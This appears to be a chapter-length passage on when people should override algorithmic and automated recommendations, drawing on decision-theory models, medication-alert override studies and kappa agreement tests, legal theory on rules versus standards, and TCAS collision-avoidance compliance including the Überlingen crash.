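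In a mathematical model by Amin and colleagues, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but treats the sources as independent, an error known as correlation neglect. Let p, h and a be the precision (one divided by the variance) of the background knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues, and let T be their sum. The expected squared error is 1/(p + h) for the person alone, 1/(p + a) for the AI alone, and 1/T + 2λa/T² for the person using the AI.

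The last term is the penalty for overlap. When λ is above one half, meaning the person already has most of what the AI knows, this penalty outweighs the benefit of a weak AI's extra information. For example, if p and h are both 1 and λ is 0.7, the person's error alone is 0.5, and using an AI with a precision of 0.5 raises it to 0.512. The AI starts to help when its precision passes 0.8, and beyond about 1.06 the AI alone does better than the person using it. If λ is above 0.75, the person using the AI never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. When λ is below one half, AI help always improves on the person's own judgment, although a strong enough AI still does better alone.

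Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would avoid all of this. They would always do at least as well with the AI as without it and would always have something to add. These results are about a model, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to later research.

A drafter can guard against double-counting by getting a list of the system's inputs before choosing a sign. In the model, the overlap hardly changes as an AI gets better at using the same sources, but a new sensor or data source can change it, which is another reason to check a criterion after an update.

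### When a person and an AI do better together

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a person and an AI make more correct yes-or-no decisions together than either would alone. They assume that when the two agree, their shared answer is the final decision. The pair then does better than either alone if and only if the AI is wrong in more than half the cases where the final decision follows the person against the AI, and the person is wrong in more than half the cases where it follows the AI against the person. The first condition is the threshold formula with equal losses and no cost, applied to overrides as a group.

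They checked the conditions against seven clinical studies in which clinicians judged each case, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, clinicians with the AI did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, who too often kept their own answer when the AI was right. In a study of bleeding risk in endoscopy videos, for example, clinicians kept their own judgment over the AI's 1,059 times and were right 410 times (39%).

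That is below a threshold of one half but well above a threshold of one in six. The overrides would have done more good than harm if following a wrong answer were more than about 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A hospital would still have to consider missed bleeding and false alarms separately, because they cause different amounts of harm.

### A limited number of overrides

Many institutions can make only a limited number of overrides. A job office, for example, has a fixed number of places at its higher level of support, and a cap on the override rate has a similar effect. An override today may therefore prevent one that would do more good next month.

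Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods. In each period the policy gives one place to the needier of two households, and the caseworker can give it to the other household if that one would benefit more. The best strategy is to override when the gain is at least as large as the extra welfare the caseworker can expect later from having one more override left.

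The simplest case has two periods and one override. In the second period the caseworker has no reason to save the override and will use it for any gain, so saving it in the first period is worth the average gain in the second. Suppose overriding gains nothing in half of all periods and 4 in the other half. The average is 2, so a caseworker who sees a gain of 4 in the first period should take it. Now suppose overriding still gains nothing in half of all periods, but nine in ten of the remaining gains are 1 and one in ten is 31. The average is still 2, but the caseworker should now pass up gains of 1 in the first period, so the chance of an override in that period drops from 50% to 5%.

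Rare, large gains therefore make waiting more worthwhile. Pokharel and colleagues also prove, for a broad family of distributions, that multiplying every gain by the same factor does not change how often the caseworker overrides. If every gain were ten times larger, the value of waiting would be ten times larger too.

The threshold formula can include the value of saving an override for later as part of c. If that value is 2, the hospital's threshold rises from one in six to one in three. The value falls as the end of the period approaches, so an annual quota would lead even a perfectly rational doctor to accept a recommendation in January but override it in an identical case in December.

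Pokharel and colleagues examined homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014 to see whether real caseworkers behave this way. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. When more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to deny it to households that would normally have received it. An increase of about 4.4 departures (one standard deviation) was associated with 19% lower odds of such a denial. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and overrides were more common in October, when the federal budget year starts, than in most later months.

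The data are weak evidence that caseworkers ration their overrides. The service had no algorithm or formal rule in those years, so the researchers inferred the usual practice with a small decision tree. They counted the 21% of placements that differed from the tree's predictions as overrides, but some of these may be the tree's mistakes. The researchers also could not observe the gain from each override, and caseworkers had no fixed quota. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that any theory in which people respond to scarcity would predict the link with vacancies, and that households who waited over the weekend might explain the Monday pattern.

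### Systems that choose what people assess

An institution can also have the system choose which cases a person reviews. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a threshold for this. If an error costs L, a review costs c and a reviewed case still has an error with probability r, review lowers the expected cost when the chance of an error without review exceeds r + c/L. With L = 10, c = 0.5 and r = 5%, the threshold is 10%. If r is 20%, the threshold rises to 25%, so less accurate reviewers should see fewer cases.

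In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) choose which parts of a case a human should assess, instead of choosing whole cases. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Inexpensive language models scored every aspect, and a selection rule chose a few for humans to assess. The rule favours aspects that affect the overall score and for which the AI's score leaves much of the human judgment unexplained.

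Predictions of the average reviewer score were almost as accurate with human assessments of only three aspects (evidence for the claims, originality and significance) as with all ten. The average error was at most 0.013 points larger on a ten-point scale. Predictions were much less accurate when the aspects chosen were those on which the AI and the reviewers were likely to disagree most. An AI that scores every paper two points too high disagrees with reviewers on every paper, but subtracting two points corrects this without any human assessment.

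The rule never selected ethics. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it, so the records contained almost nothing to learn from. Tan and colleagues recommend that institutions list in advance any such aspects that a person must always assess, and that people fully review a random sample of cases. Their results are probably optimistic because no reviewer took part. Instead, a language model extracted the human assessments from old reviews, and the target was the score those same reviewers had given.

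A system can compare every case with thousands of past ones, but only on recorded facts. A person deciding whether to override may know something that isn't in the records, such as that the patient has nobody at home, but she has to notice on her own that it matters. The system can therefore direct people's attention by selecting cases, but they still need the power to override cases it did not select.

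### When the probabilities are poorly known

Sometimes nobody can estimate q because the sign is too rare, the developer replaced the model last month, or the office never learns which recommendations were wrong. The system's confidence can stand in for an estimate only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

Fitting a threshold to past cases is risky when those cases contain few errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares fitted thresholds with ones calculated directly from the costs. When a wrong automatic action cost as much as ten reviews, the two kinds of threshold performed about equally well for a calibrated model. When it cost as much as 100 reviews, the fitted threshold for one model depended on a handful of errors and cost 0.90 per case on new data, compared with 0.59 for the calculated one.

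The losses are often as uncertain as the probabilities, but a drafter may not need exact figures for either. Among the carers in the job office's records, 65% of recommendations were wrong, so overriding is worthwhile unless rejecting a right recommendation does more than 1.9 times as much harm as following a wrong one. At the low end of the confidence interval, 52%, the limit is about 1.1. For people with a gap for any other reason, overriding is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation is more than 4.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Managers can agree on both conditions even if some think the two mistakes are equally bad and others think following a wrong recommendation is three times worse. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) takes a similar approach to allocating donated kidneys, and reports results for seven cost ratios chosen in advance.

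A drafter can also work backwards from a threshold people already accept. Doctors may consider statins for patients with a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease. According to *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, this threshold implies that missing a case is 12 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If staff reject the ratio their threshold implies, the threshold should change.

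When a quick check can settle the matter, the rule can require one. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a medical model from 1980 with two thresholds: doctors do nothing below the lower one, treat above the upper one and investigate in between. Suppose the doctor in the hospital example can make a phone call that counts as a loss of 0.5 and reveals for certain whether the tool is wrong. Calling is better than following the tool when q is above 5%, and better than overriding without the call when q is below 75%, because in each case skipping the call has an expected loss of more than 0.5. To decide to call, the doctor only has to know that q is between 5% and 75%.

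If no such check exists and the plausible values of q lie on both sides of the threshold, the formula cannot settle the case. The drafter can leave the decision to staff for a fixed period, require them to record every time the sign appears, whether or not they override, and set the condition once the office has counted enough outcomes.

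## Wording a condition so that different people apply it alike

Suppose the job office adopts its condition about carers, "a gap of more than one year, which the job seeker spent caring for a relative". A job seeker says that she looked after her father three days a week and did paid translation work on the other days. One advisor decides that she meets the condition and changes her category, while another decides that she doesn't and leaves it alone. The office chose the condition because 65% of past recommendations for carers were wrong, but that figure is a guide only if advisors identify carers the same way as the clerk who sorted the files.

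### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule settles in advance what counts, as in "override if the value is above X", while a standard, such as "override if clinically justified", leaves that to whoever applies it. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards usually take more work to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for anyone who later judges what they did. Kaplow adds that when people can easily work out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content is settled only after they act.

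The choice therefore depends partly on how often people will use the criterion. Suppose a hospital's specialists need 60 hours to agree on a rule and 5 hours to agree on a standard, and a prescriber needs 10 seconds to apply the rule and two minutes to apply the standard. The rule takes 55 more hours to write but saves 110 seconds per use, so it makes up the extra time after 1,800 uses. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, counted 4,120 kidney-dose alerts in three years at practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. At that volume, the rule would make up the extra time in about 16 months.

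This calculation leaves out the harm done when a rule covers too many cases or too few. Kaplow treats how detailed a criterion is as a separate question from whether its content is settled before or after people act. "Avoid this drug below a reading of 50" is a simple rule, and a table with a different dose for each drug, age and reading is a complex one. A drafter whose rule handles some cases badly may need a more detailed rule rather than a standard.

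### Why a list of exceptions is never complete

*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961), discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule may never have thought about roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart gives two connected reasons why nobody can settle all such questions beforehand. People can't foresee every combination of facts that will arise, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they missed. Someone who bans cars to keep the park quiet has not yet decided whether to give up some of that quiet so that children can enjoy their toy cars.

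A hospital that writes "avoid this drug if the kidneys are weak" has put safety ahead of convenience, but it may not have considered a dying patient for whom the drug is the best relief. If it hasn't, more careful wording won't help until the hospital decides whether such a patient should get the drug.

A rule can also give a bad result when its meaning is clear. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, examines a 1958 debate in which Lon Fuller challenged Hart with the example of a working military truck that a group wants to mount in the park as a war memorial. Someone could argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, so Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples. A railway station bans sleeping to stop people from living there, and a passenger falls asleep late at night while waiting for a delayed train. The rule applies because the passenger is asleep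 by any definition. The station could exempt people with tickets, but then anyone who bought the cheapest ticket each evening could live there.

Hart writes that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." He accepts that rules have exceptions "incapable of exhaustive statement" but denies that this leaves people free to do as they like. For example, someone who has promised to visit a friend may break that promise in order to care for a person who is dangerously ill, but promises are still binding.

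The "unless" clause in an override policy lets staff depart from the rule at their discretion, and the drafter has to decide how much discretion to allow. If staff may depart from the rule whenever they think its purpose requires it, the rule becomes a standard again, with a standard's drawbacks. Meehl's warning that clinicians find too many exceptions is a reason to keep the clause narrow. Schauer argues more generally in *Formalism* that a rule's language can restrict the people who apply it, and sometimes should.

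Hart is also some help in choosing between a rule and a standard. Rules work well where one easily recognised fact nearly always outweighs everything else in the case. Killing is such a fact, and its exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to describe. Where circumstances vary too much, the law requires "reasonable care" and courts work out the details case by case. A confirmed life-threatening reaction to a drug comes close to a dominating fact, so the rule "must not override" may suit it. Slightly weak kidneys call for a standard, because the right dose also depends on the drug, the alternatives and whether the patient is getting worse.

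### How an alert fires and how reviewers judge the override

Prescribing software shows an alert when an order breaks one of its stored rules, for instance about allergies, doses or drug interactions. In the system Cho and colleagues studied, a kidney alert began with an estimate of creatinine clearance, which measures how fast the kidneys remove a waste product from the blood. If the estimate was below 50 millilitres per minute and the drug was on a list of drugs that the kidneys remove or that can damage the kidneys, the software changed the suggested dose or frequency and linked to alternatives. Sonoda (2025), in *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs*, explains that patients with chronic kidney disease need adjusted doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys.

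Because creatinine readings fluctuate, the same patient can fall on either side of an exact cutoff. The system used the Cockcroft–Gault equation, which for a man multiplies 140 minus his age by his weight in kilograms, then divides by 72 times the creatinine level in his blood. A 76-year-old man who weighs 70 kg has an estimated clearance of 51.9 if his creatinine is 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, which does not set off the alert, and 47.9 if it is 1.3, which does.

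Prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts. To find out how often they had good reason, six doctors, pharmacists and nurses set criteria in advance for what counted as an appropriate override. Reviewers first checked six months of the patient's kidney readings for a steady decline in function. They then searched the record for evidence of the prescriber's stated reason, such as that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Finally, they checked the medication history to see whether the patient had already tried a substitute. The group revised the criteria on 50 randomly chosen overrides until its members agreed on more than 90% of them.

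Under the final criteria, 85 of 289 overrides (29.4%) were appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's clearance had dipped temporarily or was close to the drug's threshold. The sample included only prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts, so it may not represent the many prescribers who received just a few.

Reviewers can judge an override appropriate even if it ends badly, so an appropriate override is not necessarily an accurate one. Cho and colleagues did not track what happened to patients after inappropriate overrides.

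### What agreement between reviewers establishes

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Across the studies, prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. Agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97.

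Kappa shows how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers each call half of all overrides appropriate, they will agree on about half by chance. Agreement on 90% of cases then gives a kappa of (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.8.

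Kappas of 0.79 and above are good evidence that trained reviewers can apply a written test the same way. But the reviewers had the patient's chart and the guidelines in front of them, whereas a prescriber sees the alert halfway through writing an order. The kappas don't measure whether the prescriber could apply the same test in a few seconds. Some of the tests would not make sense at that moment. For example, reviewers often accepted "will monitor" as a reason after checking the chart, but when the prescriber gives that reason, the monitoring hasn't happened yet.

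Only 11 of the 23 studies reported a kappa, and David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston co-authored 10 of those 11. Other teams may not reach agreement as high.

High agreement within each study doesn't mean that different hospitals' tests match, either. Schauer gives the example of baseball umpires in the American League and the National League, who once called strikes differently although they were applying the same written rule. Two umpires from one league would have had a high kappa, but that score wouldn't have measured whether they agreed with umpires from the other league.

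The studies that Poly and colleagues tabulate contain some large differences of this sort. Two studies by overlapping teams judged overrides of kidney alerts by Boston outpatient prescribers between 2009 and 2011. One found 12% appropriate and the other 29.4%. How they chose cases may explain part of the gap. Two intensive care studies from one Boston hospital differed more, at 27% and 87.5%, but the software had changed between them. About half of the kidney overrides in the later study involved electrolytes such as potassium, for which the old system gave no alerts, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant. An appropriateness rate therefore depends on which alerts fire as well as on how carefully people respond to them.

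Reviewers with written criteria can also disagree. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse set criteria for each alert and then judged cases independently. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.47 on whether the alert was relevant to the patient and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded appropriately. The software did not prompt doctors for a reason when they overrode an alert, so the reviewers had to guess.

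The lower kappa, 0.28, may overstate the disagreement. The reviewers called 92% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Two people who each gave that answer at random 92% of the time would agree on about 85% of cases, so a kappa of 0.28 would correspond to agreement on roughly 89%. When nearly every case gets the same answer, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply, so a drafter should look at the raw agreement too.

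Park and colleagues also had to decide what counted as an override. According to the computer log, doctors had overridden 200 of the 382 alerts. But doctors often dropped an order after an alert and entered the same one again later. When the researchers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, the total rose to 355. Hospitals that define an override differently cannot compare their override rates.

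### Drug harm after inappropriate overrides

If reviewers' judgments are valid, patients should be harmed more often after overrides that reviewers call inappropriate. The later of the two Boston intensive care studies tested this in six units between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides and found 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not see those verdicts, looked for injuries from the drugs. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, against 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of harm were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides as for appropriate ones.

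The study was observational and found only 56 injuries. Of these, 52 were "potential", meaning something other than the drug could have caused them. The published rates imply that about 13 injuries followed inappropriate overrides, so the true ratio could be well above or below six.

The criteria and the outcome also overlapped. At least 36 of the 56 injuries were a lengthening of the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical cycle, and the researchers counted any reading over 500 milliseconds as an injury. The pharmacists' criteria included the patient's QT interval before the drug. A patient who began with a long interval was probably more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to pass 500 milliseconds whatever the prescriber did. Some of the sixfold difference may therefore be due to the patients' existing risk.

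The researchers also didn't compare overrides with alerts that prescribers followed. The result supports the view that the criteria pick out riskier overrides, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many injuries it would prevent by stopping those overrides.

### When to remove the alert

An alert with a high override rate may still be useful. In one outpatient study in the review, prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. If those samples are typical, about 71% of all allergy alerts ended in a justified override, compared with 9% of kidney alerts. The hospital should make the allergy alert fire less often, but keep the kidney alert and find out why prescribers reject it.

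An override criterion doesn't help much when an alert is nearly always wrong, because prescribers still have to read and dismiss the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that could prevent harm.

Whether to remove an alert also depends on how serious the mistakes it prevents are. Suppose an alert fires 1,000 times, its recommendation is right in 20 cases, and prescribers follow it in 10 of those. At 15 seconds per alert, prescribers spend about four hours to prevent ten mistakes. That is worthwhile if the mistakes are dangerous, but not if they only involve choosing a slightly more expensive brand, even before counting the effect on attention to other alerts.

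Often the hospital can switch off an alert in some cases and keep it in others. In the intensive care study, reviewers judged 89% of overrides appropriate when the drug definitely matched a recorded allergy, but only 69% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Switching off all allergy alerts would therefore remove some that matter. Many of the needless alerts involved acetaminophen (paracetamol) for patients whose recorded allergy was to acetaminophen combined with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone. The hospital could suppress the alert for patients who have since taken acetaminophen alone without trouble. Poly and colleagues suggest showing alerts about previously tolerated drugs without interrupting the prescriber.

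### Rewriting a rule for a kidney-dose alert

Suppose a clinic's policy says, "The prescriber may override a kidney-dose alert if clinically justified, and should monitor the patient." Two careful prescribers could disagree about almost any case, because the policy doesn't specify which facts justify an override or when monitoring is due, and "should" is ambiguous.

The Boston results suggest a replacement. Most of the appropriate overrides involved temporary dips or borderline readings. Reviewers judged 36% of overrides appropriate for renewals, but only 2 of 43 for drugs new to the patient. The clinic might therefore limit the rule to renewals for patients whose latest reading is just below the cutoff and whose earlier readings were above it. The numbers below are invented, and a real clinic's specialists would have to set their own.

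| Part | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
| Observable condition | The order renews a drug the patient already takes, and the latest clearance is at least 45 but below 50 |
| Evidence required | The latest test is no more than 14 days old, and at least two other tests in the previous six months gave 50 or more |
| Action to take instead | Renew the current dose and order a new test |
| Who may take it | The prescriber |
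| Time allowed | The new result must arrive within 14 days |
| Record to keep | The test results, with their dates |
| Fallback | Follow the alert if a required result is missing, if the new result is below 50, or if it does not arrive in time |

"Order a new test" replaces "monitor" because anyone can check whether the prescriber has ordered one. The fallback, added to the six parts of a criterion, tells the prescriber what to do when the necessary information is missing. Without it, one prescriber would treat a missing test as permission to override and another would treat it as a reason not to.

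The 76-year-old man with a reading of 47.9 can keep his dose for now if two earlier tests gave 51.9 and 53. But a woman whose readings over six months were 58, 54, 51 and now 47 also meets every condition, so the rule allows the override even though her kidneys are steadily getting worse. The Boston reviewers looked for this decline first, and her prescriber should probably follow the alert.

The clinic can add "unless each reading is lower than the one before". That exception covers her, but not a man with readings of 52, 55 and 48 who was last tested ten days ago and has been vomiting for the past two days. Dehydration can damage the kidneys quickly, so his true clearance may now be far below 48. If the clinic adds "unless the patient has been seriously ill since the test", prescribers have to decide what counts as seriously ill, so the rule now contains a small standard.

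The rule can also be too strict. It requires a prescriber to follow the alert even for a woman whose clearance has stayed at 44 for three years and whose kidney specialist chose her dose. The clinic could let prescribers depart from the rule in either direction if they write down, as their reason, a specific fact that the rule doesn't mention. If the same fact keeps appearing in the notes, the clinic can add it to the next version. Hart describes courts making "reasonable care" more definite in a similar way, by deciding one case after another.

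Every value in the table could come from the patient's electronic record, so the software could apply the rule itself and show nothing when the conditions hold. That would save time, but nothing would prompt the prescriber to ask whether the patient has been ill. A short notice with the recent readings might be a reasonable compromise.

### Testing the draft on 50 cases

Before adopting the rule, the clinic can check whether people read it alike. It takes 50 past alerts, hides what the original prescriber decided, and gives them to two prescribers who did not help write the rule. Working separately, each marks every case "override allowed" or "not allowed". Another pair judges the same cases under the old policy. The results might look like this:

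| | Old policy | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both say allowed | 18 | 18 |
| Only the first person says allowed | 12 | 2 |
| Only the second person says allowed | 7 | 2 |
| Both say not allowed | 13 | 28 |
| Cases in agreement | 31 | 46 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25 | 26 |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Under the rewritten rule, each person allows 20 of the 50 overrides, or 40%. If their answers were unrelated, both would allow 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4) and both would refuse 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree on 52%, or 26 cases, by chance. They actually agree on 46, so kappa is (46 − 26) / (50 − 26), or 0.83. Under the old policy, one person allows 30 overrides and the other 25. They agree on 31 cases and would agree on 25 by chance, so kappa is (31 − 25) / (50 − 25), or 0.24.

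Fifty cases give only a rough estimate of kappa. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.68 to 0.99 for the rewritten rule and just below zero to 0.51 for the old policy. That is enough to prefer the new wording, but not enough to choose between two drafts with kappas of 0.80 and 0.85. The clinic should also include plenty of readings near 45 and 50 in the sample, because people are more likely to disagree about those than about a reading of 20.

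The four disagreements are more useful to the drafter than the kappa. Perhaps two arose because one person counted the six months back from the latest test and the other from the day of the alert, and two because a result came from an outside laboratory. The clinic can settle both points by adding a few words. It should then test the new version on 50 different cases, since the first two readers may remember their earlier answers. Preferably, different readers should do this second test.

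A rule can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Federal probation officers could probably agree easily on who had a sex-offence conviction, but using that condition made their risk levels less accurate. The clinic therefore also has to compare the agreed answers with patients' outcomes, as the job office did with its records.

Finally, the clinic can repeat the exercise under working conditions. Prescribers see only the alert screen and get 20 seconds per case, and the clinic compares their answers with those of colleagues who had the full chart and no time limit. If the timed prescribers often make mistakes because they can't find the earlier readings, the clinic can put those readings on the alert screen. If they make mistakes even with the readings in front of them, the rule has too many conditions for the time available.

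## Rules for decisions made in seconds: collision avoidance in aviation

A pilot who receives a collision warning should start to respond within five seconds, whereas a prescriber may have 20 seconds to deal with an alert. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry, recommends a climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close. International guidance requires pilots to follow the recommendation in nearly every case. Radar records show that crews often respond late, too weakly or not at all.

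### From warning to manoeuvre

TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, direction and altitude. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), a circular from the US aviation regulator, describes how TCAS then times its alerts by estimating how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest. When 20 to 48 seconds remain, depending on altitude, it issues a traffic advisory, announced as "traffic, traffic". When 15 to 35 seconds remain, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", and the display shows which vertical speeds to fly and which to avoid. If the aircraft are closing slowly, TCAS uses distance instead of time.

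A traffic advisory is a prediction because it proposes no action, whereas a resolution advisory is a recommendation. Pilots who receive a traffic advisory should look for the other aircraft but stay on their assigned course, according to the FAA manual that Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded* reproduces.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the unit that detects the threat first chooses a direction and transmits it, and the other unit chooses the opposite direction. If both choose at once and the directions are incompatible, the unit with the higher transponder address switches. TCAS can later strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory, until it announces "clear of conflict".

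The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. TCAS assumes that the pilot reacts in five seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of gravity to a vertical speed of up to 1,500 feet per minute for an ordinary climb or descent. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, and one crew receives "climb" 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. After reacting and accelerating, the crew has about 27 seconds of steady climb left, and the aircraft gains about 710 feet in total. Each further second of delay reduces that gain by 25 feet.

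If the other crew descends as instructed, the aircraft pass about 1,420 feet apart. If it does nothing, the gap is 710 feet. If it climbs at the same rate, there is no gap. Flying opposite to an advisory can therefore be much worse than ignoring it.

### The rule and its exceptions

Pilots must follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, even if a controller has told them to do something else. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). These rules appear in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation. The guidance draws on the provisions of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

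Those warnings make good exceptions because each has its own alarm, so the pilot doesn't have to judge whether the exception applies. The general exception for danger to the aircraft is a standard, so the pilot has to use some judgment in applying it, for example when a failed engine leaves too little power to climb.

The United States allows a wider exception. Under the FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022), a crew need not follow the advisory if the crew can use "definitive visual acquisition" of the aircraft that triggered it to keep the two aircraft apart. A crew that does not respond takes responsibility for safe separation. To use this exception, a pilot has to identify the right aircraft and judge where it is going. IATA and EUROCONTROL warn pilots not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one TCAS has detected. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has also warned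 that crews could read the available guidance as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they see.

Pilots often have information that seems to justify an override, such as a controller's instructions or their own intentions, which TCAS does not take into account. For example, if an aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, TCAS may issue "level off" when the pilot was already about to do so. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of resolution advisories occurred when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

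The rule is still so strict because overriding a necessary advisory can cause a collision, while following an unnecessary one usually means a small departure from the planned path. If overriding a necessary advisory does 1,000 times as much harm on average as following an unnecessary one, a pilot would need to be 99.9% sure that the advisory is unnecessary to meet the formula's threshold for overriding it. A pilot can hardly be that sure within five seconds, because the controller may have made a mistake or the other crew may not do what the pilot expects.

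### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo jet flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had the collision avoidance system TCAS and were flying at about 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

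| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing; the Tupolev's pilot starts to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
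| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |

The Tupolev's crew had already decided to descend when TCAS recommended a climb. Six seconds later the pilot pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper, but after the controller repeated the instruction to descend, he pushed the column forward again. The controller also said the other aircraft was to the right, when it was on the left. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

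The BFU found that the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also criticised the company that ran Zurich's air traffic control for years of letting one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested. The Boeing's crew followed its own advisory to descend, but this could not keep the aircraft apart while the Tupolev was also descending.

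The written rules did not make clear which instruction the Tupolev's crew should follow. The BFU found that ICAO's rules, national regulations and the instructions from TCAS's manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. An ICAO spokesman said in AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) that the pilot in command had full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict, "including the use of ACAS" (the international name for such systems). A Russian government spokesman said that Russian rules also left the final decision to the pilot in command. He added that most domestic Russian aircraft had no TCAS, so pilots were used to following controllers.

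The Tupolev's pilots had received TCAS training in late 2000, but none of the crew had done the simulator exercises ICAO recommended, in which a whole crew works through a realistic flight.

Four months after the collision, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) instructed pilots to follow the resolution advisory and tell the controller as soon as possible. ICAO now also gives TCAS priority over controllers. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* says US crews had always done so. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller should stop giving that aircraft instructions until the pilot reports returning to the assigned course or asks for new instructions. The Boeing's crew made its report only 13 seconds before the collision, so this rule alone would probably have taken effect too late, and the pilot's rule has to work even while the controller is still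 giving the opposite instruction.

### What a year of radar data shows

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used 12 months of EUROCONTROL radar recordings from western and central Europe to compare each resolution advisory with the aircraft's vertical speed afterwards. They excluded advisories shorter than eight seconds, which may give a pilot too little time to respond. They could not assess 144 of the remaining 1,176 because the radar messages did not include the vertical speed limits that TCAS had set.

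Two methods were used to judge responses eight seconds after the advisory. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Method B allows for a five-second reaction time and normal acceleration, and counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction.

| Response after eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
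| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

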